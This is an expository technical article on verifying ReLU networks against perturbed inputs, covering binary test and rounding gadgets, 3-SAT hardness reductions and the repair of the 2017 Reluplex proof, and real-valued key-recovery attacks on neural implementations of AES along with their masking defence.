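# Binary constraints in neural networks and the verification of robustness to perturbed inputs

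## What does it mean to verify a network under perturbed inputs, and where do binary values come in?

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove what a neural network can and cannot output. It covers whole regions of inputs, each containing infinitely many points, rather than single inputs that can be checked by running the network. Its best-known problem is robustness, which means determining whether a small change to an input, such as a slight shift in the brightness of a photograph's pixels, can change the network's answer. Researchers call an input that is misclassified because of such a change an adversarial example.

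Neural networks compute with real numbers, but the binary values 0 and 1 come into the study of verification in two ways. The basic parts of a common kind of network behave like switches, and computer scientists measure the difficulty of verification by comparing it with problems in true-or-false logic.

### Networks, perturbation balls and queries

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. In *Reluplex*, an early and influential verifier, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write a layer as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where V_i is the list of values in layer i, W_i holds the weights and B_i holds the biases.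 The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. A classifier has one output per class, and its answer is normally the class with the highest output.

A ReLU neuron is active when it passes its input through and inactive when it outputs 0. Everything else in the network is linear, so the entire network is a linear function once we fix which neurons are active. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states.

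Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, define the perturbation ball around an input x as the set of all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p specifies the norm used to measure distance. Under the L∞ norm, the distance is the largest change in any coordinate, so all coordinates can change by up to ε at once, and the "ball" is a box. For an image with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A classifier f is locally robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball. The definition does not require f(x) to be correct, so a classifier that gives the same answer for every input is locally robust at every input.

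Checking robustness is one case of a more general problem, the verification query. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, define it as deciding whether a given network has an input that meets one set of linear constraints and whose output meets another. To check robustness, a verifier uses the perturbation ball as the input constraint and an unwanted result as the output constraint, such as "class 7 scores at least as high as class 3" when the correct class is 3. A ten-class problem needs nine such queries, one for each wrong class, and the network is robust if the answer to all nine is no.

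Queries can also express safety rules that don't involve perturbations. Katz and colleagues worked with 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu. One rule required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved the rule for 41 of the networks and timed out on the other four.

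### Why testing points is not enough

A network small enough to work out by hand shows what sampling can miss. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, three hidden neurons and one output. Write d for 100(x₁ − x₂). The hidden neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(d − 6), h₂ = ReLU(d − 7), h₃ = ReLU(d − 8)

and the output is

y = 0.5 − h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃.

The classifier returns A if y is above 0 and B otherwise. At the input (0, 0), all three hidden neurons are inactive and y is 0.5, so the classifier returns A. The L∞ ball with ε = 0.1 around this point is the square where both coordinates lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

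Suppose a tester lays a grid of 25 points over the square, with each input taking the values −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.1. At all of these points d is a multiple of 5. When d is 5 or less, no hidden neuron is active and y is 0.5. When d is 10, the hidden values are 4, 3 and 2, and y = 0.5 − 4 + 6 − 2 = 0.5. The same cancellation happens at 15 and 20. All 25 points therefore get the answer A with the same score, and the tester finds no sign of instability. But at (0.07, 0), which is not on the grid, d is 7, h₁ is 1 and the other two hidden neurons are at 0, so y is −0.5 and the answer is B.

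Going through the possible states of the neurons gives the complete picture:

| Value of d | Active neurons | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| up to 6 | none | 0.5 |
| 6 to 7 | h₁ | 6.5 − d |
| 7 to 8 | h₁ and h₂ | d − 7.5 |
| above 8 | all three | 0.5 |

The answer is B exactly when d lies between 6.5 and 7.5. These inputs form a diagonal strip that covers 3.25% of the square, and 25 random points would all miss it about 44% of the time. A larger sample would help with this network, but other weights can make the strip arbitrarily thin. If d is 10,000(x₁ − x₂) and the three biases are −699, −700 and −701, the strip covers only about 0.03% of the square, and a thousand random points would all miss it roughly 72% of the time.

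The table can also prove robustness, which sampling cannot do. In the original network with ε = 0.03, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.06, so d is at most 6. The first row therefore applies to the whole ball, and the answer is A throughout. The network is robust at (0, 0) exactly when ε < 0.0325.

### Finding a bad input and proving there is none

An attack on a classifier is a search for an input in the ball that changes the answer. Certifying robustness means proving that no such input exists, so that every input in the ball keeps the same answer. These two tasks require very different evidence. The single point (0.07, 0) is enough to show that an input changes the answer, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Proving robustness took an argument about all the points together. A failed attack doesn't prove robustness, since the search may have looked in the wrong places.

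The difference shows up in running times. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five input points, each with five sizes of L∞ ball. At the first point, Reluplex found an adversarial input within the largest ball, of radius 0.1, in 135 seconds. At the fifth point, proving that a ball of the same radius contained none took 14,560 seconds, about four hours. With a radius of 0.01, the proof took six seconds. Five points are too few to establish a general rule about speed, and the proofs at the second and third points were much quicker than at the fifth.

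A sound verifier never labels a non-robust case robust. A complete verifier is sound and also decides every case, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to get, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

More useful verifiers that are sound but incomplete work with approximations. For the small network with a ball of radius 0.01 around the input (0.1, 0), d runs from 8 to 12, all three neurons are active, and y is 0.5 throughout, so the network is robust. A quick verifier might bound each neuron separately and get 2 to 6 for h₁, 1 to 5 for h₂ and 0 to 4 for h₃. Combining the worst of these gives y ≥ 0.5 − 6 + 2 − 4 = −7.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove robustness, so the verifier has to reply "unknown". The bound is loose because it allows h₁ to be at its highest while h₂ is at its lowest, although the three neurons actually rise and fall together.

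Even a complete verifier may also need more time than is available in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe six image classifiers trained specifically to be certifiable. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness checks and timed out on 2,994 of them. On the network with the most timeouts, it timed out on 14.33% of the test images. That network's certified accuracy, the share of images it was proved to classify correctly and robustly, was 60.28%, but the true share could be anywhere from there to about 75%.

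Soundness can fail too, because verifiers have bugs. The competition therefore awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one. When two programs disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run that input through the network. A false claim of robustness is harder to expose if nobody can find a counterexample. For this reason, one set of competition tasks, SoundnessBench, includes networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding.

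### 3-SAT, NP and coNP

Theorists explain why verification can take so long by relating it to a problem in logic. In 3-SAT the input is a formula such as

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

Each bracket is a clause made of three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. In this example, which Sälzer and Lange use, setting X₁ and X₂ to true makes every clause true, whatever the values of X₀ and X₃. The number of possible assignments doubles with each added variable, from 16 for four variables to about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

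3-SAT belongs to the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "no" has such a certificate. One example is the problem of deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable. A single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no, but nobody knows a type of short certificate that exists for every "yes". The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly.

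The verification query fits this scheme, with a bad input as the certificate for "yes". Inputs are real numbers, though, so a bad input could have endless decimals, which would make it useless as a certificate. Sälzer and Lange proved that whenever a bad input exists, there is also one that can be written down briefly, which closed this gap in the original argument by Katz and colleagues.

A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. Suppose a procedure quickly turns any 3-SAT formula into a network and a query whose answer is yes exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Then a fast method for verification queries would also give a fast method for 3-SAT, so verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP, as 3-SAT does. Marro and Lombardi prove that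 deciding whether an adversarial example exists for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete, and that deciding whether the classifier is locally robust is therefore coNP-complete.

Calling robustness checks "hard" assumes that P ≠ NP. If P and NP were equal, every problem in NP and coNP, including these checks, would have a fast algorithm. Most theorists believe that the classes differ, but no one has proved it. An algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, was proved in November 2026, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not settle whether P ≠ NP.

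Under the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes this hypothesis. Results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected, because the running time quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) still grows faster than any polynomial. Little changes in practice either, since according to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

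This kind of hardness also describes the worst case. It rules out a method that is fast on every network, but it doesn't determine how long a verifier will take on a particular one. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes more generally that P ≠ NP could coexist with programs that work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

### Mixed-integer linear programs

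Many verifiers use general optimisation software for part of their work. A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression, subject to linear constraints, and computers can solve such problems quickly. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, also requires some variables to be whole numbers, often just 0 or 1. This requirement makes the problem NP-hard in general.

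For example, if three variables a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and no two of them may add up to more than 1, the largest possible value of a + b + c is 1. If the variables may take any value between 0 and 1, all three can be ½, and the maximum rises to 1.5. This looser version of the problem is called a relaxation. It is easier to solve, and its maximum is never below the true one but can be above it. In verification, the same kind of gap can prevent a proof that a network is robust even when it is.

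### Where binary values enter

Binary values enter in three different places, and the 2026 competition had examples of all of them.

Binary values can appear inside the network, as signals that a small subnetwork, or gadget, tests to see whether they are 0 or 1. A reduction from 3-SAT needs something like this because a logical variable must be true or false, while a network's input can also take any value in between. The competition's SAT ReLU tasks are 3-SAT formulas turned into ReLU networks in this way. The organisers know beforehand which formulas are satisfiable, so they can use the tasks to catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

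Binary values can appear in the verifier's description of an ordinary network without changing the network itself. In that description, a 0/1 variable records whether a ReLU is active. Ladner and colleagues list such a mixed-integer formulation among the methods α,β-CROWN uses for smaller networks.

Finally, the network's own neurons can be binary. In a binarized neural network, the activations and usually the weights take only two values, typically −1 and +1, which saves memory and computation. The competition included three such networks for recognising traffic signs. The largest has about 1.77 million binary parameters and 2,368 real-valued ones.

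## Can a network built from continuous functions force a signal to be 0 or 1?

A ReLU network only multiplies by constants, adds and applies ReLU. These operations are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the input changes the output by as little as we please, so any network made of them is continuous too. No such network can round every real number to 0 or 1. If a network outputs 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, then by the intermediate value theorem it also outputs every value in between for some x between 0 and 1. A continuous function that outputs only 0 or 1 on an interval must therefore be constant there, so it can't distinguish one input from another. The cryptographer Adi Shamir reaches the same conclusion in *Deep Neural Cryptography* about networks meant to clean up their inputs, stating that no continuous network can turn every possible input into bits.

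Making the network steeper narrows the range of inputs that produce fractions but never eliminates it, because a network with finite weights always has a finite slope. If the output rises by at most s for each unit of input, going from 0 to 1 requires an interval at least 1/s wide. With a slope of 1,000, that interval is at least 0.001 wide.

The input constraints of a verification query can't force a signal to be 0 or 1 either, as Sälzer and Lange point out. They have to be linear, and a linear constraint that holds at 0 and at 1 also holds at every point between them. The tightest linear constraints that allow both values therefore only restrict the signal to the range from 0 to 1.

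Designers get around the obstruction by relaxing a requirement. They can leave the signal unchanged, test whether it is binary and discard the cases where it isn't. They can round it with a steep ramp and make sure that no signal falls on the slope. Or they can give up continuity and use an activation function that jumps, such as one that outputs 0 below ½ and 1 from ½ upwards.

An activation function with a jump rounds every number exactly, and binarized networks rely on one. But a small change in the input can still flip the result, since 0.4999 becomes 0 and 0.5001 becomes 1. The rounding also has to happen inside the network, before any further arithmetic. Sälzer and Lange found that a hardness proof by Ruan and colleagues went wrong because it treated the sign of a real number as its truth value. −3 and −1 are then both "false", but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1, which are "false"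 and "true".

### Testing for binary values

The test gadget of Sälzer and Lange needs two ReLUs:

b(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

When x is below ½, the first ReLU gives ½ − x and the second gives 0. When x is above ½, the first gives 0 and the second gives x − ½. Their sum is therefore the distance between x and ½, so b(x) = |x − ½| − ½. This is 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1, the two points at a distance of ½ from ½.

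| x | ReLU(½ − x) | ReLU(x − ½) | b(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

This doesn't conflict with the obstruction, because a continuous function can be 0 at two separate points and nonzero between them, even though it can't jump from 0 to 1. The signal x continues unchanged to the rest of the network, with no rounding by the gadget. The query includes b(x) = 0 among its output constraints, so an input with x = 0.3 still runs through the network but doesn't count as an answer.

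The test also works with a tolerance. If the query only requires b(x) to lie between −δ and δ, for some δ below ½, then |x − ½| must lie between ½ − δ and ½ + δ, so x is within δ of 0 or 1. The tolerance on the signal equals the tolerance on the output because the graph of b has slope 1 or −1. If δ reaches ½, the two intervals meet at ½ and the test no longer excludes any value between 0 and 1.

A network with many binary signals can give each of them its own test output. It can also add all the tests into a single output, but then an output of 0 guarantees that the signals are binary only if they all lie between 0 and 1. In that range b is never positive, so the sum is 0 only if every test is 0. Outside it b is positive, and the tests can cancel. For example, the signals 1.2 and 0.2 give 0.2 and −0.2, which add up to 0 although neither signal is binary. One of Sälzer and Lange's later constructions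 adds up the tests without limiting the inputs, so it needs the extra constraint that every input lies between 0 and 1.

### The faulty gadget of 2017

Sälzer and Lange designed their gadget to repair an earlier one. In the original hardness proof, Katz and colleagues limited each input to the range from 0 to 1, chose a very small ε and computed

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε).

The query required this output to lie between 0 and ε. Katz and colleagues said that the condition holds exactly when x is within ε of 0 or 1, and called this straightforward to show.

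Every x from 0 to 1 meets the condition. Near 0, the first term is ε − x, which lies between 0 and ε. Near 1, the second term is x − 1 + ε, which also lies in that range. In the middle, both terms are 0, so the output is 0, which is permitted. Sälzer and Lange give the counterexample x = 2ε, which isn't within ε of 0 or 1 but for which the gadget outputs 0.

The mistake breaks the whole translation from 3-SAT. The part of the network that represents a clause adds up its three literals and caps the total at 1, with 1 − x standing for "not x". If every input is ½, every literal is also ½, negated or not. Each clause then adds up to 1.5, which the cap reduces to 1, so all clauses appear true. Since ½ also passes the faulty test, the answer to the query is yes for every formula, including unsatisfiable ones.

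The theorem itself was right, and Sälzer and Lange write that there is no reason to doubt it. Their repair replaces the old condition with b(x) = 0. In the first version of their article, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), they mention that the Reluplex team had meanwhile made a slightly different repair. That repair keeps the 2017 gadget and changes only the permitted output range, which now runs from ε/2 to ε. An x in the middle now fails because its output of 0 is too low. Near 0, the output is ε − x, which is at least ε/2 only if x is at most ε/2. The same argument applies near 1, so the values that pass are exactly those within ε/2 of 0 or 1.

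The two repairs are more similar than their formulas suggest. With ε = ½, the 2017 gadget computes |x − ½|, which is Sälzer and Lange's gadget without the final subtraction. The 2017 network was adequate, but the condition on its output was wrong. The output is largest at 0 and 1, so the condition has to exclude small outputs, but the original condition excluded only large ones.

### Rounding with a ramp

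A test for whether a signal is 0 or 1 is useful only if the query can constrain the test's output. A robustness query only compares class scores, so either the test has to affect those scores or the network has to turn its inputs into bits itself.

Marro and Lombardi take the second course with a step gadget. For a small positive number μ, it computes

step(x) = (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − μ)) / μ.

If x is 0 or less, both ReLUs give 0, so the gadget outputs 0. If x is between 0 and μ, only the first ReLU is active, and the output is x/μ. If x is μ or more, the ReLUs give x and x − μ, and dividing their difference, μ, by μ gives 1. The gadget is therefore a ramp with slope 1/μ, and its output is still fractional when x is strictly between 0 and μ. A second version, (ReLU(x + μ) − ReLU(x)) / μ, moves the ramp to between −μ and 0, so an input of exactly 0 gives 1.

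The gadget rounds exactly if no signal falls in the strip. Marro and Lombardi ensure this by considering inputs with limited precision, such as digital images, where different values are at least μ apart. To read an input between 0 and 1 as a bit, they compute step(x − ½), which gives 0 for values up to ½ and 1 for values above it. An input such as 0.3 is therefore allowed and counts as 0.

The position of the threshold matters as well as the spacing between values. In an ordinary image file, brightness takes the values 0/255, 1/255 and so on up to 255/255. Setting μ to this spacing of 1/255 fails when the threshold is ½, because the first value above ½ is 128/255, which exceeds it by only 1/510. The gadget then outputs (1/510) × 255 = ½, when it should output only 0 or 1. Halving μ to 1/510 fixes this, as does moving the threshold to 127/255.

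Marro and Lombardi track how the spacing changes deeper in the network with three rules: multiplying a signal by a constant α multiplies its spacing by |α|, a ReLU leaves the spacing unchanged, and the sum of two signals has the smaller of their two spacings. The rule for sums can fail. If one signal is 0 or 1 and another is 0 or 0.9, the rule gives a spacing of 0.9, but the sum can be 0.9 or 1, which are only 0.1 apart. This can be fixed by taking μ to be a common unit of which every signal is a whole-number multiple, which is 0.1 in this example. After a step gadget, the signals are exact bits again and the unit returns to 1.

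### How errors grow and how to remove them

Near-binary signals are harder to work with than exact bits because later layers can magnify their errors. If each input to a neuron is off by at most δ, the weighted sum is off by at most Kδ, where K is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU doesn't increase this error, because it never moves two numbers further apart. After L such layers, the error can be as large as K^L δ. With K = 2 and ten layers, K^L is 1,024, so an initial error of 0.001 may be enough to make a bit unreadable.

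The repaired Reluplex proof has to allow for such errors. Suppose each input is within δ of 0 or 1, and the formula has n clauses. A clause with three false literals should score 0 but may score up to 3δ, and a clause with a true literal should score 1 but may score as little as 1 − δ. The total can therefore be as high as n − 1 + 3δ when one clause is false, and as low as n(1 − δ) when every clause is true. The total distinguishes these two cases only if the first number is below the second, which requires δ < 1/(n + 3). For a formula with 100 clauses, the inputs must be within about 0.0097 of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange's exact test avoids this calculation because δ is 0.

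A network can also remove errors as they arise. Shamir uses a ramp with flat ends:

r(x) = 3 (ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(x − ⅔))

A ramp function can output 0 for every x up to ⅓ and 1 for every x from ⅔ upwards, so a signal of 0.2 becomes exactly 0 and one of 0.9 becomes exactly 1. If a layer of logic never produces errors above ⅓, a ramp after each layer restores exact bits, and errors don't accumulate however deep the circuit is.

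The function's flat ends restore inexact signals to 0 or 1. A simpler clamp, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), maps 1.3 to 1 and −7 to 0 but leaves 0.2 and 0.9 unchanged. To correct all errors up to δ, the ramp has to climb from 0 to 1 between δ and 1 − δ, so its slope must be at least 1/(1 − 2δ). This minimum is about 1.02 for δ = 0.01 and 3 for δ = ⅓, and it grows without limit as δ approaches ½.

Between ⅓ and ⅔, Shamir's ramp triples an input's distance from ½, so 0.45 becomes 0.35. A second ramp turns 0.35 into 0.05, and a third turns that into exactly 0. Applying the ramp k times shrinks the strip of inputs that don't give exactly 0 or 1 to a width of 1/3ᵏ, so depth can replace large weights. But an input of ½ still gives ½, however many ramps are applied.

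### Non-binary "bits" in an encryption network

The remaining strip can have serious consequences when somebody chooses inputs to exploit it. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Deep Neural Cryptography* by turning ciphers into ReLU networks. Their main example is AES-128, a version of the AES encryption standard that uses a 128-bit secret key to scramble 128 bits of data. The key is part of the network's hidden weights. A user is supposed to supply bits but can supply any real numbers.

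The basic component is what Shamir calls a corner function. The neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) outputs 1 for the bits 1, 0, 1 and 0 for the other seven combinations of three bits. Adding up such neurons gives any function of a few bits. AES repeatedly uses a substitution table, the S-box, which replaces each group of eight bits with another. Each output bit of this table is 1 for exactly 128 of the 256 possible inputs, so it takes 128 neurons, and the full table takes 1,024. The other basic operation, exclusive or (XOR), gives 1 when its two bits differ, and needs only two neurons:

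XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x)

Gerault and colleagues call the result the natural implementation. It encrypts correctly whenever the inputs are 0 or 1.

Querying the network away from the corners, however, can reveal information that is hard to obtain at the corners. Suppose an unknown corner function has 30 inputs, and an attacker wants to find the one combination of bits where it outputs 1. With binary inputs, nearly every query returns 0, and the search may take about a billion queries. With real inputs, it takes only 30, one for each bit. To find a bit, the attacker sets all inputs to ½ and adds 30 to the input for that bit. The output is positive if the bit is 1 in the special combination, and 0 if the bit is 0.

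An attack on the natural AES network uses the first step of the cipher, which combines each data bit x with a key bit k by XOR. The XOR formula above equals |x − k|. If k is 0, the inputs 0.1 and −0.1 both give 0.1, so the final outputs are the same. If k is 1, they give 0.9 and 1.1, and the final outputs usually differ. The attacker can compare the two outputs to learn one key bit, then move on to the next.

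Clamping the inputs to the range from 0 to 1 rules out −0.1, but a different attack still works. The attacker moves eight input bits slightly inwards, replacing 0 with t and 1 with 1 − t. After the XOR with the key, the eight signals entering the S-box are still off by t. An output bit that should be 0 remains exactly 0, because the small movements push every neuron's total to 0 or below. An output bit that should be 1 falls to 1 − 8t, and the later rounds of the cipher are likely to carry this change to the final output. The result therefore stays the same only when all eight S-box output bits are 0, which happens for just one S-box input, 01010010. The attacker tries different data bytes until the perturbation no longer changes the output, then XORs that data byte with 01010010 to get the key byte. This takes at most 256 tries for each of the 16 key bytes, compared with 2¹²⁸ possible keys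 in a blind search. The attack succeeded every time in Gerault and colleagues' experiments on the full cipher.

The defence begins with the ramp between ⅓ and ⅔, applied to every input. An attacker can still choose values in the strip, and the obstruction makes it impossible to round them all. Gerault and colleagues instead make the network output only zeros whenever any input lies there. They do this with a mask, a second function of the inputs. For each input, it is 0 at or below 0, rises to 1 at ⅓, stays at 1 until ⅔ and falls back to 0 at 1. In ReLUs, this is

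3 (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(x − ⅔) + ReLU(x − 1)).

The mask is the sum of these values over all inputs. It is at least 1 if any input is in the strip, and 0 if all the inputs are bits. If c is the cipher's output bit after its own clamping, then ReLU(c − mask) equals c for binary inputs and 0 whenever some input is in the strip. Everywhere else, the ramps have already produced exact bits, so the output depends only on the correct encryption of those bits and on the mask. An attacker can calculate the mask without the key, so real-valued queries reveal no more than binary ones. The output stays continuous because it fades to zero before any bit changes, which Shamir compares to darkening a theatre stage while the furniture is moved.

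The protection adds a fixed number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. Its proof applies to real numbers, but Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, recovered the key from the protected network in floating-point arithmetic, where one input value is left unrounded.

Shamir applies the same protection to networks that check digital signatures, which contain no secret key to steal. Such a network should output 1 for a valid signature and 0 otherwise. Without protection, some list of fractions might make it output 1 even though no one could find a valid signature made of bits. The faulty Reluplex gadget similarly accepted an input of all ½s as a solution to an unsatisfiable formula. With the mask, anyone who can find a real-valued forgery can also find a binary one, so forging a signature is as hard as in the original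 scheme.

### Steep sigmoids

Some networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The best known is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from near 0 to near 1. A steep version, σ(s(x − ½)) with a large s, approximates rounding. With s = 20, it turns 0.9 into about 0.9997 and 1 into about 0.99995, but 0.6 into only about 0.88, and it leaves ½ unchanged.

Unlike the ramp, the sigmoid has no flat ends, so it never reaches 0 or 1. Every sigmoid output would therefore fail the exact test b(x) = 0, so a query has to allow a tolerance. To bring the output within η of 0 or 1, the input must be at least ln((1 − η)/η)/s away from ½. For η = 0.01 and s = 20, inputs between about 0.27 and 0.73 give outputs more than 0.01 away from both 0 and 1. Doubling s halves the width of this range.

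Even so, a steep sigmoid can prevent errors from building up. With s = 20, it reduces any error up to 0.1 to less than 0.0004. The next layer of logic could multiply that error by 250 and it would still be within 0.1, so another sigmoid could shrink it again. The signals therefore stay close to binary at any depth, though they are never exactly 0 or 1.

Smooth networks can also compute exact logic at the corners, because a designer only has to match a few points. In slides for an earlier talk with the same title, Shamir builds XOR from two sigmoids:

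c₁(σ(x − k + 1) + σ(k − x + 1)) − c₂

The sum in brackets is about 1.462 when x and k are equal bits and about 1.381 when they differ. Setting c₁ to about −12.30 and c₂ to about −17.98 turns these two values into 0 and 1. When x is not a bit, this version has the same weakness as the ReLU version. Inputs of 0.1 and −0.1 both give about 0.01 if k is 0, but give about 0.83 and 1.18 if k is 1, so an attacker can still determine the key bit.

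## How does a logical formula become a question about robustness?

The usual reduction from 3-SAT gives the network one input for each logical variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and replaces "not", "or" and "and" with arithmetic. The resulting query has a separate condition for every binary test. A robustness check only compares class scores, so another step must combine all the conditions into one score.

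### Logic as arithmetic

Katz and colleagues designed the logical gadgets, and Sälzer and Lange kept them when they repaired the proof. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, which swaps 0 and 1. For a clause whose three literals add up to s, the OR gadget computes

1 − ReLU(1 − s).

If all three literals are false, s is 0, the ReLU gives 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one literal is true, s is 1 or more, the ReLU gives 0 and the gadget outputs 1. The ReLU is needed because s can be 2 or 3. If the network just added up the literals, extra true literals in one clause could make up for another clause that has none.

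The AND gadget adds the outputs of the OR gadgets. No OR gadget outputs more than 1, so for a formula with m clauses, the total y equals m only if every clause's gadget outputs 1. The table shows this at two inputs for the earlier formula, (X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

| Clause | s at (0, 1, 0, 0) | OR output | s at (0, 1, 1, 0) | OR output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
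| X₀ or X₁ or X₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| not X₁ or X₂ or X₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total y | | 2 | | 3 |

The query is whether there is an input with y = 3 whose four coordinates all pass the binary test b(x) = 0. Any satisfying assignment is such an input. Conversely, any such input consists of bits and makes every clause true, so it is a satisfying assignment. For n variables and m clauses, the network needs m ReLUs for the clauses and 2n for the tests, so a computer can construct it quickly.

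### What happens without the tests

The all-½ input that exposed the faulty gadget of 2017 is one of many false solutions. If every input lies between ⅓ and ⅔, every literal, negated or not, is at least ⅓. The literals in each three-literal clause then add up to at least 1, so the clause's OR gadget outputs 1. The false solutions therefore include a cube with sides of length ⅓ in the middle of the input space.

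For example, the eight clauses that contain x₁, x₂ and x₃, one for each pattern of negations, form an unsatisfiable formula, because each assignment makes exactly one of them false. But at (½, ½, ½) all eight OR gadgets output 1, so the total is 8, as if the formula were satisfiable. With the tests, b(x) is between −½ and −⅓ everywhere in the cube, so no point in it counts.

The tests can have any tolerance δ below ⅓. Suppose the query accepts any point of the cube whose coordinates are all within δ of 0 or 1, but still requires y = m. Rounding each coordinate of an accepted point to the nearer bit then gives a satisfying assignment. If rounding made some clause false, all three of its literals would have been at most δ before rounding, so their sum would have been at most 3δ, which is less than 1. The OR gadget would then have output less than 1, and the total would have been below m. The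 argument fails at δ = ⅓, because the point with ⅓ in every coordinate passes every test and makes every clause output 1.

This is much looser than the limit of 1/(m + 3) in Katz and colleagues' proof. They also accept totals slightly below m, so that every near-binary version of a satisfying assignment passes. A reduction only needs each satisfiable formula to have at least one accepted input, and the exact bits provide one. Requiring the full total rejects some of these near-binary inputs, such as (0.9, 0, 0) for the clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₃), but doesn't change the answer to the query.

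### One score instead of many conditions

To turn the query into a robustness check, we can charge a penalty for every fraction and every false clause. For inputs between 0 and 1, define

f(x) = K · Σᵢ (|xᵢ − ½| − ½) − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the sum of the literals in clause j and K is a positive constant. The first sum adds up the binary tests. An input at distance t from the nearer of 0 and 1 contributes −t to it, and so lowers f by Kt. The second sum charges 1 for a clause whose literals are all 0 and nothing for a clause whose literals add up to 1 or more.

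Neither part of f can be positive, so f is 0 only if every input is a bit and every clause is true. To choose a useful threshold, we also need to know how close f can get to 0 when the formula is unsatisfiable, because fractional inputs might avoid the clause penalties while incurring only a small penalty for not being bits.

A large enough K rules this out. Moving an input at distance t from the nearer bit to that bit removes a penalty of Kt. The move also changes each literal made from this input by t, so each occurrence of the variable in the formula can add at most t to the clause penalties. If the variable occurs d times, the move adds at most dt to these penalties. When K is at least d, the move therefore never lowers f.

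Now let K be at least the number of occurrences of the most frequent variable, and round the inputs one after another. We end at a corner of the cube, where every input is a bit, and the score there is at least as high as at the starting point. The highest score in the cube is therefore the score of some corner. At a corner the binary tests cost nothing and each false clause costs exactly 1, so

maximum of f = −(the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false).

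The maximum is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at most −1 if it isn't.

K = 1 is enough if we only want to tell these two cases apart and each clause contains three different variables. If the formula is unsatisfiable, rounding all the inputs of any point in the cube leaves some clause false. Before rounding, the values of that clause's three literals were t₁, t₂ and t₃, the distances by which rounding moved their variables. The binary tests lower f by at least t₁ + t₂ + t₃, and the clause lowers it by at least 1 − (t₁ + t₂ + t₃). Together they lower f by at least 1, so f is at most −1.

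Counting the false clauses correctly requires a larger K. For example, a formula can contain the eight clauses on x₁, x₂ and x₃ and the eight on x₁, x₂ and x₄. Every assignment makes exactly two of these 16 clauses false, so the maximum score should be −2. But with K = 1, at the point with ⅓ in every coordinate, the four inputs each subtract ⅓ from the score and the clauses subtract nothing, so the score is about −1.33. With K = 16, the number of times x₁ occurs, the maximum is −2. The exact count is useful in proofs about approximate answers.

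Sälzer and Lange's single-layer construction is almost the same network. It has 2n + m ReLUs in one hidden layer, two for each binary test and one for each clause, and its output is

Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ).

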